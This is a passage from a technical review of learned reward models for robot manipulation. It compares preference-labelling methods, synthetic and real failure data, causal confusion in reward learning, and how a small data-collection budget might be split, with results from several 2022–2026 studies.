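- **Detecting failures.** On 100 recordings from new scenes, Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. It caught 77% of failures but raised a false alarm on 30% of successes, averaged over seven tasks.

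Liang and colleagues acknowledge that eight frames are too few to capture every important event in a long task, and that the training data don't cover many rare or task-specific failures. The model also has no information about contact forces or how firm a grasp is, so it can't detect a loose grip until the object visibly moves. It isn't trained to recognise dangerous states either, although the researchers suggest adding another head for that.

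### Other sources of preference labels

Robometer forms each preference pair with an automatic rule, but for RoboArena data that rule relies on partial credit assigned by human evaluators. In the talk *Beyond Human Feedback*, Zhang, one of Robometer's developers, describes the model as trained entirely on automatically generated preferences, which is true only of how the pairs are formed. Some other methods rely more on people, while others use a VLM or compare robot actions instead.

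A single overall verdict doesn't record why an annotator preferred one trajectory to another. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed, carefulness or neat placement, and choose the better trajectory for each. If trajectory A puts the cup on the plate quickly but roughly, and trajectory B does it slowly and gently, the annotator can prefer A for speed and B for carefulness.

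A single VLM-based reward model takes the name of the quality as an input. Different people may write "speed", "fast" or "efficient", and the model can learn that these mean much the same. For a quality l, the return is

R(A, l) = Σ_t g(frames 1 to t of A, l),

where g scores the video up to frame t. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the difference between R(A, l) and R(B, l), and the method adds up the losses for all qualities that the annotator judged. Here, as in T-REX, the preference acts directly on the reward. One drawback is that a longer video adds more terms to the sum, so its length can influence the return.

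Torne and colleagues keep the scores separate instead of combining them into one reward. They train a policy to reproduce all the recorded behaviour, good and bad, with each trajectory's scores as additional inputs. At test time, they set those inputs to high scores. In one simulated task, the data show a robot putting a nut on the left peg quickly or on the right peg slowly, and the goal is to put it on the right peg quickly. Because place and speed have separate scores, the policy can combine the correct peg with the faster motion.

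The method beat success-only rewards and ordinary preferences by 38 percentage points across four real and two simulated tasks. Both the richer labels and the unusual policy contributed to that gain. Annotators also have to make several judgments per pair, which would be hard with hundreds of thousands of pairs.

RL-VLM-F gives a vision-language model the final frames of two trajectories and has it pick the one closer to the goal or answer that there is no difference. When Liang and colleagues ran this method with GPT-5 mini on the unseen scenes, it chose the better of two attempts at the same task 55.5% of the time, compared with Robometer's 82.5%. For videos of different tasks, the figures were 65.1% and 97.6%.

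Labels that are wrong almost half the time would be of little use for training. Some of the mistakes may be "no difference" answers, which a team could discard. The final frame also doesn't show earlier events such as a collision, and GPT-5 mini is a 2025 model, so a current VLM given the whole video might do considerably better.

**Action error.** RoboMonkey compares proposed robot actions by their mean squared error from the demonstrated action, and uses the resulting preferences to train a model that checks actions before the robot executes them. If the demonstrator moved the gripper forward by 5 cm, a proposal of 4 cm has a squared error of 1 and a proposal of 2 cm has a squared error of 9, so the 4 cm proposal is labeled better. These labels can be computed automatically once demonstrations exist. But if the demonstrator went around one side of a cup, an equally good route around the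 other side would have a large error, so the method would mark it as worse.

### Choosing the pairs and the loss weights

The training configuration on Hugging Face gives equal weight to four kinds of pair: those with a partly rewound trajectory, those with a fully reversed one, those whose trajectories differ in quality, and those whose trajectories come from different tasks. About half of the requested pairs are therefore made by rewinding or reversing a trajectory. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out each kind.

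| Pairs left out | Tau, unseen scenes | Tau, LIBERO-90 | Gap, unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Different tasks | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Different quality | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Rewound | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Rewinding made the largest difference, even on real failures. One likely reason is that a rewound video also comes with falling progress targets, which train the progress head directly, while an ordinary failure affects that head only through the shared layers. An equal mixture is a reasonable starting point, but the team removed whole categories without varying their shares, so another mixture might work better.

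Rewinding a failure can also give the wrong label. The paper allows rewinding on any source, and the code can apply it to failed RoboArena attempts. If the robot drops the cup and the program plays the fall backwards, the video labeled as worse ends with the cup back in the gripper. Rewinding only successes would be safer.

For attempts with partial credit, the code on Hugging Face pairs two attempts only if their scores differ by at least a set minimum, which is 0.2 in the configuration. Five attempts with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1 form ten pairs, and eight of them meet this minimum. The code excludes 0 against 0.1 and 0.4 against 0.5, where a small scoring error could reverse the label. A minimum of 0.5 would leave five pairs, only one of which compares two failures, so the model would learn little about partial progress.

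Liang and colleagues don't report testing different limits. A team can set its own by having two people score the same attempts. If their scores often differ by 0.2, a limit of 0.2 is too low. When attempts are close but still informative, people can compare them directly and mark ties, though Robometer's preference loss would need a target of 0.5 for ties.

The balance between the losses seems to matter less. On LIBERO-90, tau was 0.92 with equal weights, 0.90 with double weight on preferences and 0.88 with double weight on progress. The gap between successes and failures changed more, from 0.46 with equal weights to 0.35 with double weight on preferences and 0.37 with double weight on progress. Removing the success loss lowered tau on unseen scenes from 0.64 to 0.60.

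Because the preference and progress heads are separate, a practitioner should check both on the same held-out failures. If neither ranks the attempts correctly, the model probably needs more varied pairs. If only the preference head ranks them correctly, more comparisons may not help. It then makes more sense to add progress targets for some failures or apply a preference loss directly to the rewards.

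## How synthetic failures mislead a reward model

More varied pairs help a reward model only if the failures in them resemble those that robots make. Even when correctly labeled, synthetic failures can contain artifacts of how they were made, omit whole types of failure, or differ from real ones in frequency or severity. Each problem would affect the model's scores differently.

| Difference from real failures | Example | Likely effect on the scores |
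|---|---|---|
| Telltale signs | In every failed video, the arm retraces its path | The model ranks new synthetic failures almost perfectly but real ones much less well |
| Missing types | No training video shows a spill | Overall ranking looks good, but spills score nearly as high as successes |
| Wrong frequency or severity | Most training videos fail, or every failure undoes the whole task | Ranking is roughly right, but scores are consistently too low or too high |

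### Telltale signs

In a rewound video, the arm retraces its path exactly. A reward model that can recognise failures by this backward motion has less need to learn what a dropped cup looks like, even if Zhang and colleagues are right that physically impossible scenes do no direct harm. If a robot drops the cup and carries on towards the plate, nothing moves backwards, so the model's score may keep rising.

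A clipped video often stops while the arm is still moving. A model could learn that a moving arm in the last frame means failure, and then give a high score to a robot that drops a cup and returns to rest. Robometer's random start and end points should remove most of this clue, since its better videos also stop in mid-motion.

Simulated failures look different in every frame. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler visual clue, background colour. They trained a reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of trajectories from a simulated pushing task, where all the better trajectories had a blue background and all the worse ones had a grey background. When they swapped the colours, the model chose the better trajectory in only 23% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On a similar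 task with a wall in the way, it chose the better trajectory in 11% of pairs.

A model trained on real successes and simulated failures could go wrong in the same way. A team can check for this by scoring some simulated successes. If these successes score as low as the simulated failures, the model is probably responding to the rendering.

### Missing types of failure

A rewound video of a success shows flawless work until it reverses. A policy's failure often develops more gradually, as small errors compound. Tian and colleagues argue that altered successes can't faithfully represent these failures, in which the policy keeps reacting to the results of its own mistakes.

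Rewound videos also leave out recovery, because they end after the reversed part and never show progress falling and then rising again. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* and offer ReSTEP, a dataset of real mistakes. It contains 3,156 recordings of a two-armed robot handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the frames in which the robot made a mistake, such as closing the gripper on nothing or dropping an object. All the recordings end in success, so they show recoveries but no final failures.

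The researchers used the labels to train their own progress model and an existing one, SARM. Since both models learned from the same real mistakes, comparing them doesn't show whether those mistakes are better training data than rewound videos.

### Wrong frequencies and severities

ReSTEP also shows how much the frequency of mistakes depends on who controls the robot.

| Task and controller | Recordings | Recordings with a mistake |
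|---|---|---|
| Parcels, person | 1,953 | 18 (1%) |
| Bottles, person | 959 | 66 (7%) |
| Bottles, policy with human corrections | 244 | 179 (73%) |

ReWiND, by comparison, rewinds each training video with 80% probability. No single rate would suit all three rows.

The rate matters most when the video is ambiguous. In the earlier case, the gripper blocks the view of the cup, and progress is 0.6 if the grasp worked and 0.2 if it failed. The average prediction is 0.4 if half the training videos with this view show a missed grasp, but 0.56 if only one in ten does. A model trained on the first mixture would give too little reward to a robot that rarely misses.

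Synthetic failures can also misrepresent how severe a failure is. A rewound video lowers the cup as slowly as the robot raised it, whereas a cup dropped from 30 cm lands in a quarter of a second, or about seven frames at 30 frames per second. A model trained only on slow reversals may barely lower its predicted reward after a sudden drop.

Real recordings of failures can still mislead a reward model, because someone has to choose the progress labels. During a mistake, Wang and colleagues lower the target progress no faster than it was rising beforehand. If it was rising by 0.01 per frame and the robot drops a bottle over seven frames, the target falls only from 0.50 to 0.43, even if the bottle ends up back where it started.

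### A two-feature example

An invented example shows why correct labels may not be enough. Suppose a reward model describes each finished attempt with two numbers. The first, x₁, is the share of the expected arm motion that the robot completed. The second, x₂, is 1 if the object is in place and 0 otherwise. The return is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

A success has features (1, 1), and a video rewound all the way to the start has features (0, 0). The Bradley-Terry probability that the success is better is then

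P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂))].

The probability and loss depend only on the sum of the weights. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, so adding more of these pairs cannot distinguish them. But the two sets of weights score attempts missing from the training data differently.

| Attempt | Features | Return with weights (1, 1) | Return with weights (2, 0) |
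|---|---|---|---|
| Success | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rewound failure | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full motion with an empty gripper | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Unusual success with little motion | (0.3, 1) | 1.3 | 0.6 |

With weights (2, 0), the model's reward does not depend on the object. The model ranks the empty-handed motion above the unusual success with probability 1/[1 + exp(−1.4)], or about 0.80. With weights (1, 1), it ranks the unusual success higher with probability 0.57.

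Adding one real failure, in which the robot completes the motion with an empty gripper, creates a new pair that ranks (1, 1) above (1, 0). The motion is the same in both attempts, so their returns differ by w₂. With weights (2, 0), the model assigns this preference a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, while with (1, 1) the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training therefore raises w₂. If the weights still sum to 2, the model ranks the unusual success above the empty-handed motion once w₂ exceeds about 0.82.

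Rewinding by different amounts helps a little. A video rewound halfway has features (0.5, 0), so its reward differs from that of a success by 0.5w₁ + w₂, which gives the object more influence. But the model can still order all these pairs correctly with weights that ignore the object.

Progress labels could make the problem worse. If the arm moves steadily, x₁ equals t/T throughout a successful video and decreases with the labels when the video is reversed. Weights (1, 0) then fit every frame perfectly, and any weight on the object adds error.

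A simulated missed grasp also has full motion and no object in place, but it adds a third feature, x₃, which is 1 for simulated images. If the success in the pair is real, the difference in returns is w₂ − w₃, so the model can fit the pair by rewarding an object in place or by penalising the simulator's appearance. Pairing the simulated failure with a simulated success removes x₃ from the difference and leaves w₂, as with the real pair.

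### Causal confusion in reward learning

Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a model relies on something that accompanies success in the training data but doesn't cause it. Before today's video reward models existed, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated tasks: moving a fingertip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

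As in D-REX, the team produced worse trajectories by adding random actions to a good policy. They ranked the trajectories by the task's true reward, so the labels were correct. They then trained a small network on 52,326 pairs, using measurements such as positions and joint speeds as inputs rather than images.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
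|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so they didn't expose the error. In the reaching task, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin. Fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and reinforcement learning increased joint speeds far beyond those in the data.

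In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, so the score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head. The policy trained on this learned reward did this, and its average return under that reward was 277, compared with 124 for the policy trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the fault was in the reward itself.

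Tien and colleagues also removed all information about the food from the reward model's inputs. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without receiving that information, so only the reward model needed it.

Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised feeding success from 6% to 60%, but scratching success never rose above 1.3%. Penalising the policy for moving away from the training data made performance worse.

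A preliminary test collected ten rollouts from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old trajectories, and continued training. After 50 rounds, the reward model still ranked test pairs well, but the policy still performed poorly. So although one pair is enough to correct a reward model with only two features, adding a policy's own failures may not quickly correct one with dozens of inputs.

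### Later tests with images

Hwang and colleagues found similar confusion in simulated tasks where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour. A reward model trained on images of the picking task chose the better trajectory in 83.3% of pairs. When the team swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 16.7%. For the pulling task, it fell from 100% to 5.3%.

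Their remedy is to record a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". The reward model represents the trajectory as a vector φ, and a frozen language model turns the instruction and the reason into vectors θ and ψ. The return is the dot product φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it. The return then has two parts:

R = φ_reason·θ + φ_rest·θ.

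The stricter of two versions applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the first part and penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the second part. This encourages the model to explain the preference with the stated reason.

When the reward model was trained on four tasks with reasons, its accuracy after the colour swap was at least 96% on every task. Part of the improvement came from the variety of tasks, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. Training on all four without reasons raised accuracy on picking from 16.7% to 53.3%. A program generated the reasons, which were always relevant, whereas human explanations would be less consistent. The team did not test the method on a real robot.

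Robometer makes a similar error on real video. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that it predicted progress of about 0.5 on a cup-stacking task before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked.

*CriticHack* tested whether Robometer recognises failures involving the wrong object. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. Robometer separated successes from all failures fairly well (ROC-AUC 0.850), but it separated successes from wrong-drawer failures little better than chance (0.539). When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

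The overall score hid this weakness because most failures were easy to recognise. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, then

overall ROC-AUC = λ × (ROC-AUC on wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (ROC-AUC on other failures).

The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts and failed in other ways in 68.7%, so λ, the share of failures involving the wrong drawer, was about 0.17. This implies a ROC-AUC of about 0.91 on the other failures. If half the failures had involved the wrong drawer, the same model's overall ROC-AUC would have been only about 0.73.

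Training policies on Robometer's reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. On a real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's own success signal.

Robometer's training already includes videos of mismatched tasks, but these often also differ in their objects or surroundings. *CriticHack* therefore recommends adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

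### Comparing reward models with human rankings

In a 2026 ICML paper, Tian and colleagues tested the reward models ReWiND, GVL (using GPT-5) and Robo-Dopamine on real robot videos from RoboArena. Robo-Dopamine is a VLM fine-tuned to predict progress, and it also receives an image of the completed task.

The evaluation covered 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. For every pair of rollouts with different human scores, the researchers checked whether the model's total reward ranked them in the same order as the human scores.

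| Type of task | Number of tasks | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing | 427 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Turning an object to a new position | 68 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Pouring | 30 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using a tool | 47 | 0.52–0.62 |

On tool use, the models scored only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. In one pouring video, nuts fell outside the plate while the rewards from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. In another video, from the researchers' own robot, all three models gave high rewards even though a lid hit a bowl that the robot was instructed to avoid.

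Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of failure data. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but only ReWiND was trained on synthetic failures. The three models also differ in size, inputs and other training data, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic failures. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with synthetic failures, with real ones and with neither, then comparing the three versions on the same rankings.

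Other factors may also explain the lower accuracy on harder tasks. If most policies do badly at tool use, their human scores may be close together and harder to order. RoboArena's scores record the furthest point a robot reached, so a robot that spilled something later might keep a high score. Collisions and spills may therefore affect the accuracy figures less than the two videos suggest.

The stronger evidence comes from the earlier experiment that added failures to GVL's prompt, where videos helped on simple tasks and frame-by-frame scores helped on harder ones. In one example with those scores, GVL sharply reduced the reward when the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper. The model was otherwise the same, so the improvement came from the added examples. But the experiment didn't include synthetic failures in the prompt, which might also have helped. Without rewound pairs, Robometer was clearly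 worse at ranking real failures, so synthetic failures can be useful despite their flaws.

### Are more failures the right solution?

Tian and colleagues discuss four objections to their call for more failure data. One is that VLMs have already been trained on many examples of accidents and mistakes from the web. They reply that a model doesn't learn from these general examples which robot behaviour people would penalise, or by how much.

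Lee and colleagues offer some support for the reply. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the top score of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel. It also gave a 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, so not all its errors were overestimates. Both this model and the GPT-5 used for GVL date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

Another objection is that video leaves out touch, force and sound, so a reward model can't judge some failures however many examples it sees. Tian and colleagues answer that people can evaluate the rollouts without force or touch sensors. That is reasonable for a visible spill, but RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and may have noticed things the cameras missed. The feeding experiment also shows how badly a reward can fail when its inputs omit something important. More examples of failure won't help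 a model recognise a loose grip if loose and firm grips look identical on camera.

Better estimates of uncertainty don't remove the need for failure data. In the two-feature example, models with weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) assign the empty-handed motion returns of 1 and 2. Their disagreement could indicate that the reward is unreliable, but it doesn't show which model is right, and there would be no disagreement if every model had learned to reward the motion. Tian and colleagues make the related point that it is extremely hard to estimate from successes alone how often a model will mistake a failure for a success.

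*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests a method called IMPEC in small grid worlds. In some tasks, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Because the agent in the training data stops at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward still water. IMPEC asks for judgments on the rollout whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, then places that rollout in a complete ranking.

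On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 over five runs. On a task to reach a particular door, it made almost no difference (1.67 compared with 1.58). Overall, the statistical evidence for an improvement was modest. IMPEC chooses from existing rollouts, so someone still has to collect failures that can reveal the confusion. Uncertainty seems more useful for deciding which failures to label than for replacing them.

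The last objection is that engineers should specify rewards formally instead of learning them. In signal temporal logic, for example, they can require that the cup reach the plate within 20 seconds, stay there for two seconds and never experience more than a certain force. Engineers can inspect and debug such a rule, and it needs no preference data. Tian and colleagues reply that formal rules have been hard to apply to the full variety of real-world tasks, but they expect such rules to complement learned rewards.

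Combining a rule with a learned model seems plausible. The rule can define exactly what counts as success, but a robot with only cameras still needs the model to judge whether the cup is on the plate. Training that model well would again require examples in which the cup looks in place but isn't.

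## Choosing between real and synthetic failures on a budget

A laboratory that wants a reward model to handle a new task can get examples of failure by letting its policy fail, staging failures by hand, or building a simulation of the workspace. In November 2026, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared these options by adapting one reward model, Robometer, with failures from four sources. They used the same five tasks and successful demonstrations throughout. The tasks required a Franka robot arm to put a spoon on a plate, put a roll of tape in a box, take the lid off a pot, pour the contents of a cup into a box, and stack cups.

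### What each source costs

| Source | How it works | Labels | Collected per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided arm | A person moves the arm through a failure, resets the objects and replays the motion on camera | Human | 4 failures, 1 success |
| Policy rollouts | The policy π0 attempts the task | Human | 20 attempts with any outcome |
| Human video | A person fails at the task with their own hand in the same scene | Human | 19 failures, 1 success |
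| Simulation | A program alters a successful motion in a simulated copy of the scene | Automatic | 29 failures, 1 success |

Guiding the arm takes the most time per trajectory because it occupies the robot twice. A policy rollout takes roughly half as long to collect, and a human video needs no robot. The team ranks simulation as the fastest source but gives no times in minutes for any of the methods.

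That ranking depends on how many simulated failures are useful. The team had to reconstruct the objects in 3D, align the simulated cameras with the real ones, and define collision shapes for hollow or thin objects such as the cups and the pot lid. If this set-up takes four hours per task, it averages about 8 minutes per failure over 29 failures, or 24 minutes per useful failure if only ten improve the model. A human video that takes two minutes to record and label would be faster either way.

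### Scripting failures in a copy of the scene

The simulation program starts from one successful recording and cuts out the long idle stretches. It then repeats these steps:

1. Move the object to a slightly different position and adjust the arm's path to match.
2. Choose a stage of the task and one of seven perturbations.
3. Keep the motion before that stage, alter the rest and calculate the new joint angles.
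4. Replay the result in two simulators, MuJoCo and OmniGibson.
5. Keep the trajectory only if it fails in both simulators, gets the same score in both and ends in a stable state.

To adjust the path, the program computes

T′_gripper = T′_object × T_object⁻¹ × T_gripper,

where each T is a matrix that describes a position and orientation, and the prime marks the new scene. The gripper therefore keeps its position relative to the object. If the cup moves 10 cm to the left without turning, the path also moves 10 cm to the left.

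The seven perturbations stop the robot before a stage, leave the gripper open, make the arm bump the object, move the arm too little, halt it while it carries the object, release the object early, or shift the goal. None makes the robot handle the wrong object, the mistake Robometer failed to detect in *CriticHack*.

To label the result, the program checks for about five milestones: touching the object, grasping it securely, lifting or partly manipulating it, aligning or placing it, and completing the task. A milestone counts only if the robot has reached all the earlier ones. With k milestones reached, the partial credit is

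p = 0.2k.

If the robot touches, grasps and lifts the cup but then releases it early, k is 3 and the credit is 0.6. The robot keeps this credit after the drop, and training uses it as the progress target for the last frame. The model may therefore learn to predict 0.6 for a cup lying on the table.

Requiring two simulators to agree should remove many failures that come from one simulator's faulty physics. It may also remove realistic slips, because small differences in friction can change how they end. From the remaining failures, the program selects 29 that look different from one another and cover a range of perturbations and scores.

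### Five trajectories per task

The team adapted a separate copy of the released Robometer model for each source, pooling data from all five tasks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the adapted models on 250 human-scored rollouts, half from π0.5 and half from MolmoAct2. The test excluded π0 rollouts, which could have given an advantage to the models trained on π0's failures.

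With five trajectories per task, all four sources improved Robometer, and guided failures helped most. Human videos improved Robometer's ranking of trajectories more than policy rollouts did, even though a hand looks quite different from a gripper.

However, sets with the same number of trajectories can contain different numbers of failures. In later trials, π0 stacked the cups 45% of the time, so five of its rollouts would contain fewer than three failures on average, while the guided set always contained four.

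A person staging failures can also choose a wider range of outcomes. Robometer requires paired scores to differ by at least 0.2, so five attempts with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 form ten pairs, while five with scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 form six. The wider range may explain part of the advantage of staged failures. It would also fit the experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a world model learned more from altered demonstrations than from the same number of policy failures.

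The team also put five examples from each source into the prompt for GVL, which here used GPT-4o, but they made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues did improve GVL's rankings by showing it videos of real failures, but they used GPT-5 and added written descriptions of what went wrong. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and the examples might help a current VLM more.

### When more data makes the model worse

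| Source | Trajectories per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided arm | 5 | The team did not test larger amounts |
| Policy rollouts | 5, 10 and 20 | Ten worked as well as five guided trajectories, but twenty were worse than no adaptation |
| Human video | 5, 10 and 20 | Little change |
| Realistic simulation | 5 to 30 | Improved up to ten, then declined and was worse than no adaptation at 25–30 |
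| Plain simulation | 5 and 10 | Matched realistic simulation at five, but was worse than no adaptation at ten |

The realistic version used OmniGibson and a photographic reconstruction of the workspace. The plain version replayed the same trajectories in MuJoCo with untextured objects and a standard background. Since the simulators differ too, the result doesn't isolate the effect of visual realism.

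More data also meant longer training, because the team trained for three steps per trajectory. Five trajectories per task gives 75 steps and twenty gives 300, counting only the trajectories from the source itself. Longer training can move the model further from its original version and make it forget some of what it learned from Robometer's much larger dataset. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of the extra data.

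But training length can't explain the whole pattern. Training with human videos involved the same increase in steps and changed the results very little. At ten trajectories per task, realistic simulation helped and plain simulation hurt, although both were trained for the same number of steps. To separate the effect of training length from that of the data, researchers could train on the small dataset for 300 steps and on the large one for 75.

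Ten trajectories per task is therefore unlikely to be a general limit. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that a failure detector kept improving as they added training examples, up to about 31,000. Their simulated examples covered 52 tasks, whereas the Johns Hopkins experiment produced each task's simulated failures by altering a single demonstration. A thirtieth variation of one motion probably teaches a model less than a new task does.

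### Training a robot with the adapted rewards

The team then used DSRL to train π0 on three tasks, with either the unadapted reward or one of the four adapted ones. They used five trajectories per task for the guided-arm reward and ten for each of the others. They tested each policy in 20 trials per task, in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which reward the policy had been trained with.

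With the unadapted reward, policies removed the lid in 80% of trials, poured successfully in 35% and stacked cups in 5%, for an average of 40%. The adapted rewards averaged between 60% and 73.3%, and guided failures produced the highest average. Success at removing the lid ranged from 70% to 100% with the adapted rewards, so adaptation did not help in every case.

On cup stacking, training with the unadapted reward reduced π0's success rate from 45% to 5%. The team attributes this to Robometer predicting progress of about 0.5 before any cup had moved. But a constant prediction of 0.5 shouldn't cause such a drop by itself. If the training adds this prediction to the usual reward of −1 per step, each step earns −0.5, and the robot still does best by finishing quickly. The predictions probably also changed in misleading ways during the attempt, or that training run went badly.

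The evidence that adaptation helped is fairly good. Policies trained with even the worst adapted reward succeeded in 36 of 60 trials, compared with 24 of 60 for the unadapted reward, a difference of 20 percentage points or about 2.2 standard errors. However, the team trained only one policy for each combination of reward and task, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

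The evidence for choosing one source over another is much weaker. The best and worst sources differed by 44 successes to 36, or 13.3 points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.733 × 0.267/60 + 0.60 × 0.40/60) ≈ 0.085,

so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Comparing the best of four sources with the worst also exaggerates the difference. If all four had a true success rate of two-thirds, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points on average. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, similarly warn that comparisons with 20 to 30 real trials are usually too small to separate policies. Detecting a true difference of 13 points with 80% probability would take about 190 trials per source.

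The sources may still differ in quality, since the results would also fit a true advantage of 25 points for guided failures. But nothing here shows that guided failures are worth their extra cost.

Every Johns Hopkins policy also learned from a person's report of whether each attempt succeeded, but the team didn't train a policy with those reports alone. In Fang and colleagues' cup-stacking test, DSRL reached 60% with only a success signal. The setups differ too much to compare the percentages directly, but the success reports may account for much of what the Johns Hopkins policies learned.

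The choice of reward models also favored policy rollouts and human videos over guided failures. For each source, the team used the 250 test rollouts to select the best amount of data and the best of three training seeds. They chose from nine models each for policy rollouts and human videos, but only three for guided failures. If the models differed only by chance, the best of nine would score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. The advantage was probably smaller in the later robot trials, because they were separate and offline scores predicted their results only loosely.

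The comparison also leaves out the work of the test rollouts, for which the team had to run and score ten times as many trajectories as they collected by guiding the arm. Because Robometer had already learned from many failures, including some on the same type of robot, the results don't show how much failure data a new reward model would need.

### Combining sources

Each Johns Hopkins model used failures from only one source, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would work better. Liang and colleagues' survey of reward models gives a reason it might. Simulators let researchers choose which failures to create, but limit them to the simulator's appearance, physics and list of mistakes. Policy rollouts are closer to what happens in use, but include only the mistakes that the policy makes.

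Pacaud and colleagues tested a mix of two kinds of synthetic failures for failure detection. They made some by altering robot motions in a simulator, and others from recordings of real successes by changing the instruction or replacing the final image with the first one. The table shows the accuracy of the same VLM on three real-world test sets.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
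| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Edited real recordings | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Neither the simulated nor the edited examples helped consistently on their own, but combining them improved accuracy on all three sets. The combination also had more examples (30,876, compared with 18,166 simulated and 12,710 edited), so its size could explain some of the gain. A fairer test would keep the number of examples constant.

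The resulting detector was much less reliable on other real failures. On edited recordings similar to its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 85%, the highest of the 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested. On two sets of real policy rollouts, it reached only 50% (chance) and 57%. All five specialised detectors that the team could compare with the original models did worse than those models, so training on failures can damage a VLM's existing abilities.

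Adding generated clips to real recordings improved detection in FailureGen, but Santhosh and colleagues didn't compare those clips with additional real failures collected on the same budget. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether someone with another day should generate clips or run the robot.

### Splitting a small budget

The evidence supports a few decisions about a small budget, but no study has compared different ways of dividing it. A reasonable procedure for one new task would be:

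1. Record about 30 policy rollouts, score them and set 20 aside for testing. The scaling results support testing, because without it the team could have chosen a model that was worse than the original. The number 20 is a judgement.
2. Test the unadapted reward model. If it ranks the rollouts well, new failures may be unnecessary. The unadapted Robometer already worked fairly well for removing the lid, while the offline test correctly identified it as poor for stacking cups.
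3. Look for free recordings of similar tasks. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, offer 2,288 real policy failures from the ArmnetBench tests in Robometer's training format. Using them is a judgement, because nobody has tested whether they help on a different robot. Successes and failures still need trimming to similar lengths. Each episode also appears three times, once per camera, and all three copies must stay on the same side of the split between training and testing.
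4. Stage about five failures with different amounts of progress, based on mistakes seen in the rollouts. The experiment supports using five. Choosing human video for most of them is a judgement based on cost, and guiding the arm makes more sense when the failure depends on how the gripper touches the object.
5. Add up to ten policy rollouts and retrain from the original model, keeping the new version only if it does better on the test. The results support caution about adding more. Keeping the number of training steps fixed is a judgement, but it avoids one possible cause of the decline.
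6. Build a simulation if the scene will also be useful for other work, or if the failures would be dangerous to stage. This is a judgement about set-up costs. The one available comparison suggests that plain images are enough for five trajectories and that realistic ones are better for ten.
7. After training the robot, record its new failures and repeat the test. Tian and colleagues recommend a similar cycle in which real failures improve the simulator and simulated failures improve the reward model. They regard synthetic failures as an addition to real ones, but they haven't tested the full cycle.

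For an eight-hour day, the budget might look like this. The times are invented and include labelling.

| Data | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rollouts for testing | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Policy rollouts for training | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Human videos of failures | 3 | 2 | 6 |
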